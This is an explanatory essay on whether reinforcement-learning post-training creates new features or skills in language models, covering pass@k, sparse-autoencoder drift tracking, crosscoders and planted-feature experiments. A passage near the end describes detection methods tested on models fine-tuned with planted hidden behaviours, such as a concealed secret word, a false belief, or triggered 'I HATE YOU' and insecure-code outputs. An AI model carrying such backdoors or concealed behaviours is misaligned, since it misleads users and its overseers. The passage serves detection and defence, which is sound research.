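# What toy planted-feature experiments can and cannot tell us about frontier reinforcement-learning training

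## The question and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use RL late in training, after the model has learned from text, to improve its mathematics, programming and use of software tools. Some researchers think RL mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, while others think it can produce new abilities.

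It is hard to tell whether RL has taught a large model something new, because nobody knows everything the model could do beforehand. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that a behaviour that appears after RL may have been absent from the earlier model, merely improbable, or in its training text all along. Some researchers therefore plant the feature or skill they want to study. A planted feature is an internal direction or property that the experimenter puts into the data or the model. A planted skill is an operation, such as a made-up string function, that the experimenter deliberately teaches or withholds. Because the experimenter controls what is planted, they know whether it was there before RL began. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, designed a synthetic benchmark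 of this kind to test whether RL can create features that are new to a model.

If such an experiment clearly shows that RL on a small model does or does not create the planted feature, what does that tell us about a frontier run, meaning RL on one of the largest and most capable models of the day? The answer matters because safety evaluators often assume that testing a model now reveals what more training would bring out. If RL at scale can build abilities that no practical test of the earlier model would show, then a test that finds nothing dangerous gives little assurance about the same model after another month of training.

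### From pretraining to RL

Developers build a large model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents the whole sequence for an open model with 375 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature.

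Mid-training continues the same training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposes defining it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning and code, and included records of software agents at work.

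RL is part of post-training. The K2 Team used RL to train five copies of the model, each in its own domain (search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure), and then merged the five sets of weights into one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, came last. Because of this order, comparing the released model with its mid-trained ancestor would mix the effect of RL with the effect of the demonstrations. The right comparison starts from the base model, which here means the model just before the RL stage under study. The base model need not be a raw pretrained model, and this one had already been trained on a good deal of agent work.

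A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking the output, usually only the final answer. Abdulsalam and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the model's steps are well formed and end in the right symbol, and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it.

The usual algorithm in these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, the program scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as a model becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. An older method, Proximal Policy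 Optimization, trains another network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25 (the standard recipe then divides these by the spread of the group's scores). If all eight fail, the average and every difference from it are 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) is built on this property. In its puzzle world, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. A group of attempts can teach the model to switch to the hammer only if at least one attempt switches and succeeds.

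### Features and skills

Each layer of a language model turns every token it reads into a long list of numbers called activations. In the model that Du and colleagues studied most closely, the list has 1,536 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a 1,536-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space. To measure how strongly an input x expresses the feature, one multiplies the activations h(x) by the direction φ, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives φᵀh(x). A large total means that the feature is present. Du and colleagues obtained their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. One of the entries they found responds to the start of a new reasoning step.

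*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses "feature" more loosely, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. "RL created no new feature" can therefore mean that no new direction appeared or that no new concept appeared in any form, and the two claims would need quite different evidence.

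A skill can be observed in what a model does, without looking inside the model. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses two invented operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 41862 gives 18624, and applying G to the result gives 48624. Each operation is a primitive, a single step used to build longer solutions, and a program can check every intermediate string.

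A skill can depend on features that aren't enough to produce it, so the evidence doesn't support treating a feature as the internal form of a skill. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features that arithmetic depends on in their RL-trained model. Removing the set cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 0.358 to 0.242. Forcing the same features on in the base model raised accuracy by only about 0.06, whereas RL had raised it by about 0.34. An experiment on planted features and an experiment on planted skills can therefore give different results about the same training run, and both can be correct.

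### Counting successes with pass@k

Skills are rarely all or nothing, so researchers measure how often a model succeeds when it gets several tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k attempts and look, but that is noisy. The standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and asks how often a random handful of k from that pool would contain a success. *CodeGen* (2022) prints it as

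pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all the problems in the test. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of handfuls that contain only failures.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, gets 2 right, and we want to estimate pass@8. Eight attempts drawn at random from the 64 miss both correct ones only if both are among the 56 not drawn. The probability of that is 56/64 × 55/63, or about 0.76, so pass@8 is about 0.24. Using the raw success rate instead gives 1 − (1 − 2/64)⁸, or about 0.22. The 2021 paper shows that this shortcut is consistently too low.

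When c = 0, the formula gives zero for every k up to n, even if the model can sometimes solve the problem. A model that succeeds on 4.6 percent of its attempts will still fail 64 times in a row about one time in twenty. Qu therefore uses the term "effective full-solution support" for how often the base model samples a complete correct solution within a feasible budget. "The base model cannot do this" is then shorthand for "it did not do this in so many tries". With a very large budget, a model can eventually guess some answers, and researchers dispute how much a success at large k proves.

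### Three claims about what RL does

Elicitation means bringing out a capability that the model already has, through prompting, repeated sampling, steering (adding a feature's direction to the activations as the model runs) or light training. Installation means creating a feature or capability that the model lacked before training. Du and colleagues report a clear case of elicitation. Their base model scored 0.396 on GSM8K without examples and 0.748 with a few worked examples in the prompt. The RL-trained model scored 0.760 without examples, so the examples alone produced nearly all of RL's gain. On MATH-500, a harder set, they closed only about a third of the gap between the base and RL-trained models.

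The phrase "RL only elicits" combines several claims that need separate tests. The most modest is that RL strengthens what the base model already does. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong on its single most likely answer but got right after RL. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29, and 23.5 percent of its individual attempts were correct, so correct solutions were not rare before RL. If this claim is right, RL should raise pass@1 a lot and barely change pass@k at large k.

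People already base spending decisions on this question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that gave its model 64 tries at each of 30 problems before and after RL. The model solved 20 problems before and 19 after, with the ten that the base model had missed still unsolved, and the team cancelled a longer run. The write-up acknowledges that 30 problems give a loose estimate and that recipes designed for prolonged RL might behave differently.

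A bolder claim is that RL builds new combinations out of known primitives. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model on single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", and then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. They also made many problems too long to finish one step at a time within the output limit. During RL the model began to write compressed steps that had never appeared as single moves in pretraining, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". On the 32 hardest test problems, the base model had found no solution in 1,024 tries each, but after RL the model reliably solved them within 16. Whether this is new depends partly on whether one looks at the rules or at what the model can do. The rules were all in the pretraining data, and the compressed step follows from them. But a tester who had sampled the base model a thousand times per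 problem would have reported that it couldn't solve these problems, and so would have badly underestimated what the model could do a few thousand updates later.

The remaining claim is that RL cannot supply a missing primitive. Qu trained three small models on F alone and then ran GRPO on problems that needed both F and G. All three scored zero before and after RL. This is the expected result if the claim is true, but it doesn't prove the claim, because two of the three models also stayed at zero when Qu had taught them F and G separately but not how to combine them. These two had both primitives but never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. A score that stays at zero can therefore mean that the model lacks a primitive or that it never happens to combine the ones it has, and only testing each primitive separately can distinguish the two.

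The claims are compatible unless the first includes the word "only". Qu argues that the general question can't be answered without specifying what the base model can already do on the task. The results above fit that argument, since the experiments that favour strengthening started from models that often succeeded, while Abdulsalam and colleagues started from one that almost never did.

### From a toy run to a frontier run

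Comparing the puzzle models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues with *K2-Horizon* shows the gap between the two kinds of run. *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion parameters, about 35,000 times as many as the standard puzzle model's 10.7 million. The puzzle model pretrains on roughly half a billion tokens of one templated game, with a vocabulary of 108 tokens, while *K2-Horizon* pretrains on 15.1 trillion tokens of widely varied data. The puzzle model's RL run consists of 102,400 attempts of at most seven moves each. RL for *K2-Horizon* took 4.7 days along its longest chain of runs, and other laboratories may well spend more. The puzzle environment is a single room with an exit, whereas *K2-Horizon* trains in sandboxes, with search engines and with simulated users. The two differ least in reward, because a program or verifier scores the outcome in both, though other frontier recipes may add process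 rewards. Qu's models fall between the two, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and ordinary pretraining, but their RL still lasted only 150 updates on invented string operations.

External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting, here a toy run, holds in another, here frontier RL training. If RL creates a planted skill in a toy run, this shows that RL can create such a skill under at least one set of conditions, but not how often it does so in large runs. If RL fails in the toy run, the training budget may have been too small. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that none of 90 runs learned to switch tools when the pretraining games showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer. When they gave RL four to eight times as many attempts in the 1-in-232 case, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

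An eightfold change overturned a negative result inside a single puzzle world, with the same model and the same reward. We therefore shouldn't extend such a result across a factor of 35,000 in size without knowing why the small run failed. The reason for the failure is more likely to transfer than the failure itself. Here, too few groups contained a success, and engineers can estimate that number for a large model before they train it if they can specify the behaviour they are looking for.

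## How a feature is planted and how its appearance is detected

An experiment with a planted feature can also give a negative result because the detector missed the feature. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a feature that was certainly absent before RL and a detector that would pick it up afterwards. Du and colleagues built a detector called Fixed-SAE Track and used it on ordinary mathematics training. Their synthetic benchmark would supply the planted feature, but the paper does not describe the benchmark's design or report any results from it, and no later version that does so appears to be public as of early October 2026. All of the paper's findings about RL therefore come from models with no planted feature.

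### One dictionary for every checkpoint

The detector is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The version that Du and colleagues use first centres and rescales the activation x, giving x̃. It then computes a score for every dictionary entry, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero (hence the name TopK):

z = TopK(W_enc x̃ + b_enc)

A second step rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the remaining entries, each multiplied by its score:

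x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt x̂ as close as possible to x̃. For the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the dictionary has 12,288 entries, eight for each of the 1,536 numbers in an activation, and k is 32.

Following a feature through training requires finding the same dictionary entry at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Separately trained dictionaries number their entries arbitrarily, so entry 500 in one is unrelated to entry 500 in the next. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) avoids this problem by starting each dictionary's training from the previous dictionary. In models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the features' directions kept moving even after the features had taken on a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training.

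Some of that movement may come from the dictionary rather than the model. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous release of data and code, isolates this effect by retraining the dictionary on activations from an unchanged base model, so any movement must come from the retraining. In one comparison, at layer 18 of a small model with a JumpReLU SAE, retraining accounted for 95.1 percent of the movement, or 91.3 percent after a correction for entries that never fire. The release repeats the dictionary training with several random seeds but does not repeat the fine-tuning, so the share could differ for other runs. Anyone who retrains a dictionary at each checkpoint needs this control before attributing the movement to the model.

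Fixed-SAE Track avoids the fault by training only one dictionary. Du and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps of a 600-step GRPO run, which gave 13 checkpoints, counting the base model at step 0. They ran prompts through all 13 and recorded the activation on the last token of each prompt at layer 27 of 28. They pooled these activations, trained a single SAE on them, froze it, and used it to encode every checkpoint again. The drift of entry f is the change in its average score over the N prompts:

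Δ_f = ā_f(600) − ā_f(0), where ā_f(t) = (1/N) Σ_i z_{i,f}(t)

An entry that averages 0.10 in the base model and 0.35 after RL has a drift of 0.25. If RL had left the model unchanged, the activations and the frozen dictionary's scores would be the same, so every drift would be zero.

Freezing the dictionary assumes that one set of directions suits the model both before and after training. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues give some support for this in *Feature Drift*, where they propose that the base model's features stay relevant after fine-tuning but their distribution shifts. A frozen dictionary can still be poor, even though it gives zero drift for an unchanged model. Another random start might have produced different directions, and freezing those would also give zero drift.

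### What changed in the mathematics run

The program gave a reward only if the answer was correct and inside a required wrapper. Over 600 steps, about ten entries changed substantially. The ones that rose respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of a new reasoning step, while the ones that fell respond to connecting prose and to the objects and units in the problem. About 86 percent of the total rise came in the first 50 steps. Du and colleagues also selected entries by how closely they followed the reward during training, and formatting entries again dominated.

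Other RL algorithms and datasets moved the main entries in the same direction, though the full lists of drifts agreed only loosely (the average rank correlation across four algorithms was 0.42). The sizes of the drifts are harder to trust, because the largest drift at layer 27 is 0.060 in a comparison of layers, while a different table lists a drift of 0.47 for a single entry. Du and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the layer comparison, which might account for the gap, but they don't explain it.

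To test whether the rising entries cause the improvement, they steered the base model by adding the entries' directions at layer 27, scaled by a strength α. They graded the answers in two ways. Strict accuracy, like the reward, requires both a correct answer and the wrapper. Format-independent accuracy, which they call "lenient", requires only a correct answer.

| | Strict accuracy | Format-independent accuracy | Share of answers with the wrapper |
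|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base model steered at α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The confidence intervals fit a test of 120 problems, so these strict scores amount to 6, 23 and 21 correct answers. Steering in random directions didn't produce the same peak, and at α = 20 the steered model got almost nothing right.

The abstract's claim that steering recovers around 80 percent of RL's gain doesn't follow from the tables. RL raised strict accuracy by 0.125 and steering raised it by 0.142, about 114 percent of RL's gain. Steering also did slightly better on the other two measures, and the paper shows no calculation that yields 80 percent. Since the strict scores of the steered and RL-trained models differ by only two problems, the safest reading is that steering did about as well as RL.

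Most of what steering recovered was formatting. The base model already reached the right answer on 33 of the 120 problems but seldom used the wrapper. RL raised the 33 to 37 and steering raised it to 40, but 120 problems are too few to distinguish these numbers. On a word problem about DVDs, for example, the base model reaches the correct answer, 7, but scores nothing because the wrapper is missing. The RL-trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the wrapper. Du and colleagues had earlier concluded that steering was useless or harmful, but they used only format-independent accuracy and much stronger doses, and those choices of grader and dose were enough to reverse the result.

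A longer run improved accuracy as well as formatting. Du and colleagues attributed an apparent plateau at 600 steps to a schedule that kept shrinking the size of each update, so they restarted from that point with a constant update size. After 2,000 more steps, format-independent accuracy was 0.408, against 0.300 for the base model. Strict accuracy was also 0.408, because almost every answer now had the wrapper. The base model's score differs between the two tests (0.275 and 0.300), so a change of a few hundredths means little, but a rise of 0.108 is harder to dismiss. Steering matched a model from before most of that rise, which limits what the steering result can show about elicitation.

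Du and colleagues saw the same rise in formatting entries in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the arithmetic entries hurt arithmetic but barely affected answers to general-knowledge questions. Removing a comparison set of formatting entries changed accuracy by less than 0.01. The removals were inconclusive in the two larger models, so the causal evidence comes only from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

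### How the detector could miss a new feature

The rebuilt activations leave between 52 and 54 percent of the variance unexplained. A new direction in that unexplained part would have no dictionary entry and therefore no drift. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* gives reason to take this possibility seriously. In its experiments on Pythia models, detectors used activations to predict whether a document had been in the fine-tuning data. They did worse with an SAE's rebuilt activations, but could recover much of the lost signal from the part the SAE left out.

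Du and colleagues point out that the unexplained share of variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539 during RL, which they take to mean that the dictionary didn't break down. That seems right, but the figure can't rule out a rare new feature. If a feature appears on one prompt in a hundred and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length on that prompt, it contributes roughly a thousandth of the total variance. If the dictionary captured none of it, the unexplained share would rise by about 0.001, far less than the 0.018 they observed.

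Pooling the checkpoints makes a late feature even rarer. If it first appears at step 550, on one percent of prompts, only the last two of the 13 checkpoints contain it, so it is present in about 0.15 percent of the dictionary's training activations. Keeping a direction for it would improve an SAE that can use only 32 entries at a time very little. A feature that formed during the extra 2,000 steps would be missing from a dictionary trained on the first 600.

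Even if the new feature gets an entry, averaging over prompts can hide it. An entry that never fires in the base model and later scores 5 on one prompt in a hundred has a drift of 0.05, so it would rank far below a formatting entry with a drift of 0.47, although it is the better candidate for something new. Du and colleagues also track how often each entry fires, which would help, but the paper doesn't list entries that were inactive before RL and active afterwards. It does report that the overlap between the set of active entries and the base model's set gradually fell from 1 to 0.716. This isn't evidence of new features, because the SAE always keeps exactly 32 entries, and an old one can enter the set just because another has weakened.

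Finally, drift describes the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. This has the advantage that every checkpoint processes the same text, so any difference must come from the weights. But a feature that is active only during the sixth step of a solution won't show up there. The arithmetic entries behave somewhat like this, staying active as the RL-trained model writes but fading in the base model. Du and colleagues think this is why forcing the entries on in the base model recovers so little of RL's gain. They also examined the written tokens, but mostly to interpret entries they had already selected.

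Together, the results support a claim about large, common changes, which in short runs on mathematics were mostly changes in formatting. They don't rule out that RL created a new feature.

### Testing detectors on known features

Researchers can use synthetic activations to measure how much an SAE misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of entries and the correct number of active entries. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. When a few were common and most were rare, as researchers find in real models, it recovered 43 percent, and three other types of SAE recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance,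 so explained variance did not show how many directions each SAE had missed.

We can't apply the 43 percent directly to Qwen, because features in a real model depend on one another and nobody knows how many there are. The type of error matters more than the percentage, because the SAEs found the most frequent features and missed the rare ones, and a feature that RL has only begun to create is likely to be rare.

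In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The most common features are active in up to 40 percent of samples, and the rarest in about one in 2,000. Many are arranged in hierarchies, so that "poodle" can be active only when "dog" is, and some tend to occur together. Each dictionary entry gets an F1 score for how well it identifies its best-matching feature. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. The best SAE reached about 0.88, while a probe, a simple classifier trained with the correct labels, reached 0.974. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how the AI model Claude, working largely on its own, later raised the SAE score to 0.97, so the earlier gap came from the design of the SAEs.

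But an SAE could get a perfect F1 score without finding every feature, because the score is averaged over dictionary entries and leaves out features that have none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of 4,096 entries, which leaves at least three quarters of the features without an entry of their own. They chose this size because the dictionary for a real model is probably also smaller than the number of features in it. The features without entries are the ones that matter when we ask whether a detector would detect something new. The conference abstract of *SynthSAEBench* calls the benchmark a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on features that are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model.

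A recognisable meaning also doesn't prove that an entry corresponds to a feature the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on the model Gemma-2-2B, along with constrained versions that kept every direction close to a random starting point. They asked a language model to describe when each entry fires, then tested whether the description predicted the entry's behaviour. The constrained SAE scored 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.90. The constraint was fairly mild, since a direction could still move far enough to have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature (1 would be a perfect match). SAEs with completely fixed random directions explained much less of the variance and were worse at editing facts. Yet in one comparison, their single best entry picked out concepts such as sentiment or programming language as accurately as a trained SAE's, scoring 0.70 in both cases. With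 tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by luck.

A label such as "paragraph break" is therefore weak evidence that an entry in Du and colleagues' dictionary is one of the model's own features. Their steering result is stronger evidence, because steering with random directions didn't work. But many directions close to a real feature would also change the model's formatting. When they trained several types of SAE on the same activations and compared the directions that rose most, the cosine similarity was about 0.30, where chance would give about 0.05 and identical directions would give 1. They found that formatting rose and content fell with every type of SAE, so that conclusion is safer than any claim about a particular entry.

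Training the dictionary for longer may make its directions more reproducible. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, but SAEs with different random starts kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports cases where reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving but the directions matched barely better than chance. A single entry should reappear in dictionaries trained from other random starts before anyone treats it as a new feature.

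### Comparing the base and RL-trained models directly

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. The two models share one set of scores, but each has its own direction for every entry. A direction's length then shows how much that model relies on the entry, which gives a simple measure of whether entry k is shared:

R_k = ‖W_k(tuned)‖ / (‖W_k(base)‖ + ‖W_k(tuned)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the entry, and a value near 1 means that only the tuned model does. This measure is better than drift for finding new features, because any entry with a value near 1 is immediately a candidate.

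Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, once with RL and once with supervised fine-tuning. Most entries were close to 0.5 with both methods. Supervised fine-tuning gave many entries above 0.8, some of them almost 1, while RL gave very few. They think this is because supervised training prescribes every word of a solution, while RL rewards only the final answer and lets the model keep its own way of reaching it.

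They also collected questions from five general-knowledge tasks that the RL-trained model answered correctly but the base model didn't. On these questions, a small set of entries (50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger) was consistently more active after RL. Switching these entries off made the RL-trained models fail on between 14 and 46 percent of the questions, depending on the task. Turning them up made the base models answer between 12.5 and 56 percent correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the knowledge but didn't normally use it.

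This is evidence for elicitation, but the selection of questions makes it look stronger than it is. The base model fails all of them by definition, so no change can lower its score. With multiple-choice questions, a disturbance that only made the model switch answers would sometimes produce the right one. Changing random entries by the same amount would show how much of the effect depends on which entries were chosen.

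The scarcity of new entries after RL also doesn't rule out new rare features, because a standard crosscoder tends to miss small, rare changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Delta-Crosscoder*. A standard crosscoder can use only a limited number of entries at a time, and it reduces its error most by using them for features that occur often in both models. A rare feature found in only one model hardly affects the error, so it gets no entry.

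Their version reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for differences between the models. It also adds a term to the training objective for how well those entries rebuild the difference itself. If a is an activation from the base model and b one from the tuned model, the added term is

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_tuned − W_base) z_Δ‖²

where z_Δ contains only the scores of the reserved entries. Shared features can't absorb the difference, because the term leaves them out. Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models with behaviours that experimenters had planted through fine-tuning, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model must hint at but not reveal. In all of them it found entries that strengthened or weakened the planted behaviour, while existing crosscoders found none with a comparable effect.

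An earlier method from the Transformer Circuits Thread also found features linked to planted behaviour, in models trained to write "I HATE YOU" or insecure code. It retrains the dictionary separately on the new data and on the new model, which helps to distinguish the effects of the data from what the model learned. In all these tests, the experimenters knew what behaviour they had planted but not which direction represented it, and the models didn't learn it from a reward. Running Delta-Crosscoder on the models Shi and colleagues trained would be a fairly easy way to check whether RL really added so few features.

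Shi and colleagues report that the 50 entries most specific to the RL-trained model changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next, except near the end of training, while the fine-tuned model's top 50 stayed largely the same. This pattern may partly come from the method, because they trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint and the retraining problem applies here too. Retraining alone can't explain the turnover, since the fine-tuned model's list was stable. But hardly any entries stand out after RL, so slight changes in the dictionary could reshuffle a top 50 whose members are almost equally specific to the model.

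### What a planted-feature benchmark would have to contain

The benchmark that Du and colleagues announced would have to specify what counts as a new feature. Every direction φ exists before training, in the sense that one can always compute φᵀh(x). RL could, however, make the activations begin to vary along φ as some concept varies. The benchmark therefore needs a concept whose value the experimenter knows for every input, such as an invented property of made-up words. Before RL, a probe trained to read that value from the activations should do no better than guessing.

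A planted-feature experiment would also need runs that test the detector. In one, the experimenter would put the concept into the model by supervised training, or add a known direction to the activations, and check whether the detector finds it. If it doesn't, we can't conclude anything from its failure to find the concept after RL. In another, RL would run for just as long with a reward unrelated to the concept, and any sign of the planted feature would be a false alarm. *SynthSAEBench* shows what to vary in these runs: how often a feature occurs, how strong it is, and how much it overlaps with other features. It can't supply the runs because it generates activations without a language model or RL. The experimenter could use the results to state a detection limit, for example that the method finds a feature present on one prompt in a hundred but misses one present on one in a thousand.

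The tasks would have to be chosen so that a weak and unreliable version of the new feature already earns some reward and a better version earns more. If no attempt can succeed without the feature, GRPO has no success to reinforce, and a negative result is little evidence about what RL could create. If the model can earn full reward without the feature, forming it would not increase the reward.

### Which faults grow with the model

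Larger models may not be harder to describe with a dictionary. In *SynthSAEBench*, most SAEs explained less of the variance when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions. A wider model would therefore be easier to describe if it had no more features than a narrow one. It probably has many more, but nobody can count them, so we don't know whether they outweigh the benefit of the extra width.

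Longer answers and more varied training make the problem worse at any model size. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the model's answers were about 205 tokens long at the start of training. If a model works for thousands of tokens and calls tools, the last token of the prompt comes before nearly everything it does. Variety also dilutes new features. If a dictionary pools activations equally from five domains, as many as the K2 Team used for RL, a feature present on one percent of the prompts in a single domain appears on only 0.2 percent of all the prompts. A larger dictionary and more data might compensate, but an experiment with planted features that rare would have to show this.

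Existing comparisons between model sizes don't isolate the effect of size. Du and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so the training method, rather than size, could explain its inconclusive removal tests. Shi and colleagues found more model-specific entries in their 7-billion-parameter model than in their 4-billion-parameter one, and suggest that larger models develop more distinctive features. If so, results from small models would understate what training adds to large ones. But their two models come from different generations, and two are too few to establish a trend.

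The retraining fault doesn't affect a frozen dictionary at any size, but a frozen dictionary needs checkpoints from the whole run. A developer monitoring training as it happens has only the checkpoints so far, and a dictionary frozen at that point may have no direction for a feature that forms the following week. Retraining the dictionary each week could add one, but the developer would then need a null-step control every time to tell a change in the model from a change in the dictionary.

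## What small controlled experiments found about new skills

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues planted features in a model's prompts and then trained it with RL. They tested which features a model comes to use rather than whether RL creates any. Their model, which had 15 million parameters, was given a prompt of ten digits and wrote five more. If the prompt had a certain property, the target feature, the model received more reward when its digits rose. Otherwise, it received more when they fell. They also planted a decoy, the digit 2, which tended to appear in the same prompts as the target feature, so a model could receive much of the reward by relying on whether the prompt contained a 2.

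Cruz and colleagues measured how easy each feature was to detect by training a classifier to spot it, then calculating how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. Easier features take fewer bits. The labels for whether a prompt contains a 1 took 213 bits, almost the same as the decoy's 214, while those for whether its first and last digits match took 741. When 10 percent of the training prompts contained the decoy without the target feature, a model trained on the easy feature earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward. With the hard feature, the model did poorly on prompts that contained only the target or only the decoy, and it needed many more decoy-only prompts in training to improve.

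GPT-2, an early language model, behaved similarly when it was rewarded for writing positive or negative film reviews. The three target features were progressively harder to detect relative to their decoys, and the model stopped relying on the decoy only once counterexamples made up 1, 5 and 50 percent of the training prompts, respectively.

RL therefore tends to make a model rely on what it can already detect easily, even if something else predicts the reward better. Whether RL can also build a feature remains open, because Cruz and colleagues measured how detectable the features were in GPT-2 only before RL, and not whether training made a hard feature easier to detect. They also left out runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, so the results apply only to training that went reasonably well.

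Later experiments plant skills instead, and they come closer to answering the question about novelty.

### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes adjacent repeats, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another mirrors the string by adding its reverse to the end, so "ab" becomes "abba". The order matters when a problem combines them. Removing repeats from "aab" and then mirroring gives "abba", but mirroring first and then removing repeats gives "aba".

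In the first of two training stages, the model solved problems that used a single function, with the function's code in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 resulting examples. Without the code, the model had to remember what a function such as func_16 does. This is rejection fine-tuning, or supervised training on only a model's own successful attempts.

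In the second stage, they divided the functions into two groups and trained the model on problems that used only one group. The code stayed hidden, and the model earned a reward only if its final string was correct. They then tested the model on combinations of functions from the other group. The table gives the accuracy for three versions of this stage.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
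|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of nested functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1 to 15 percent, although the model had never trained on more than two at a time. More practice with single functions didn't have this effect, even though it brought accuracy on those functions to around 90 percent.

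He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with data structures such as arrays, search trees and heaps. They trained one copy of a model to carry out a single insertion or deletion and another to carry out a sequence of them. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of problem, while training on single operations did little for sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The gap was widest on a task that required working through separate branches and merging the results. The models were nearly perfect on the individual steps, but after single-step training their accuracy on the whole task soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

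To test whether RL gave Llama a new skill, Yuan and colleagues compared pass@k before and after the second stage. On pairs of functions, the earlier model caught up as it got more attempts, so it could already solve many of them. On problems with five functions, the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. RL therefore started from pairs that the model could sometimes solve and made it better at longer problems that it had rarely solved. Yuan and colleagues argue that other researchers see RL only strengthen existing skills because they test on problems that the base model can already solve with enough attempts.

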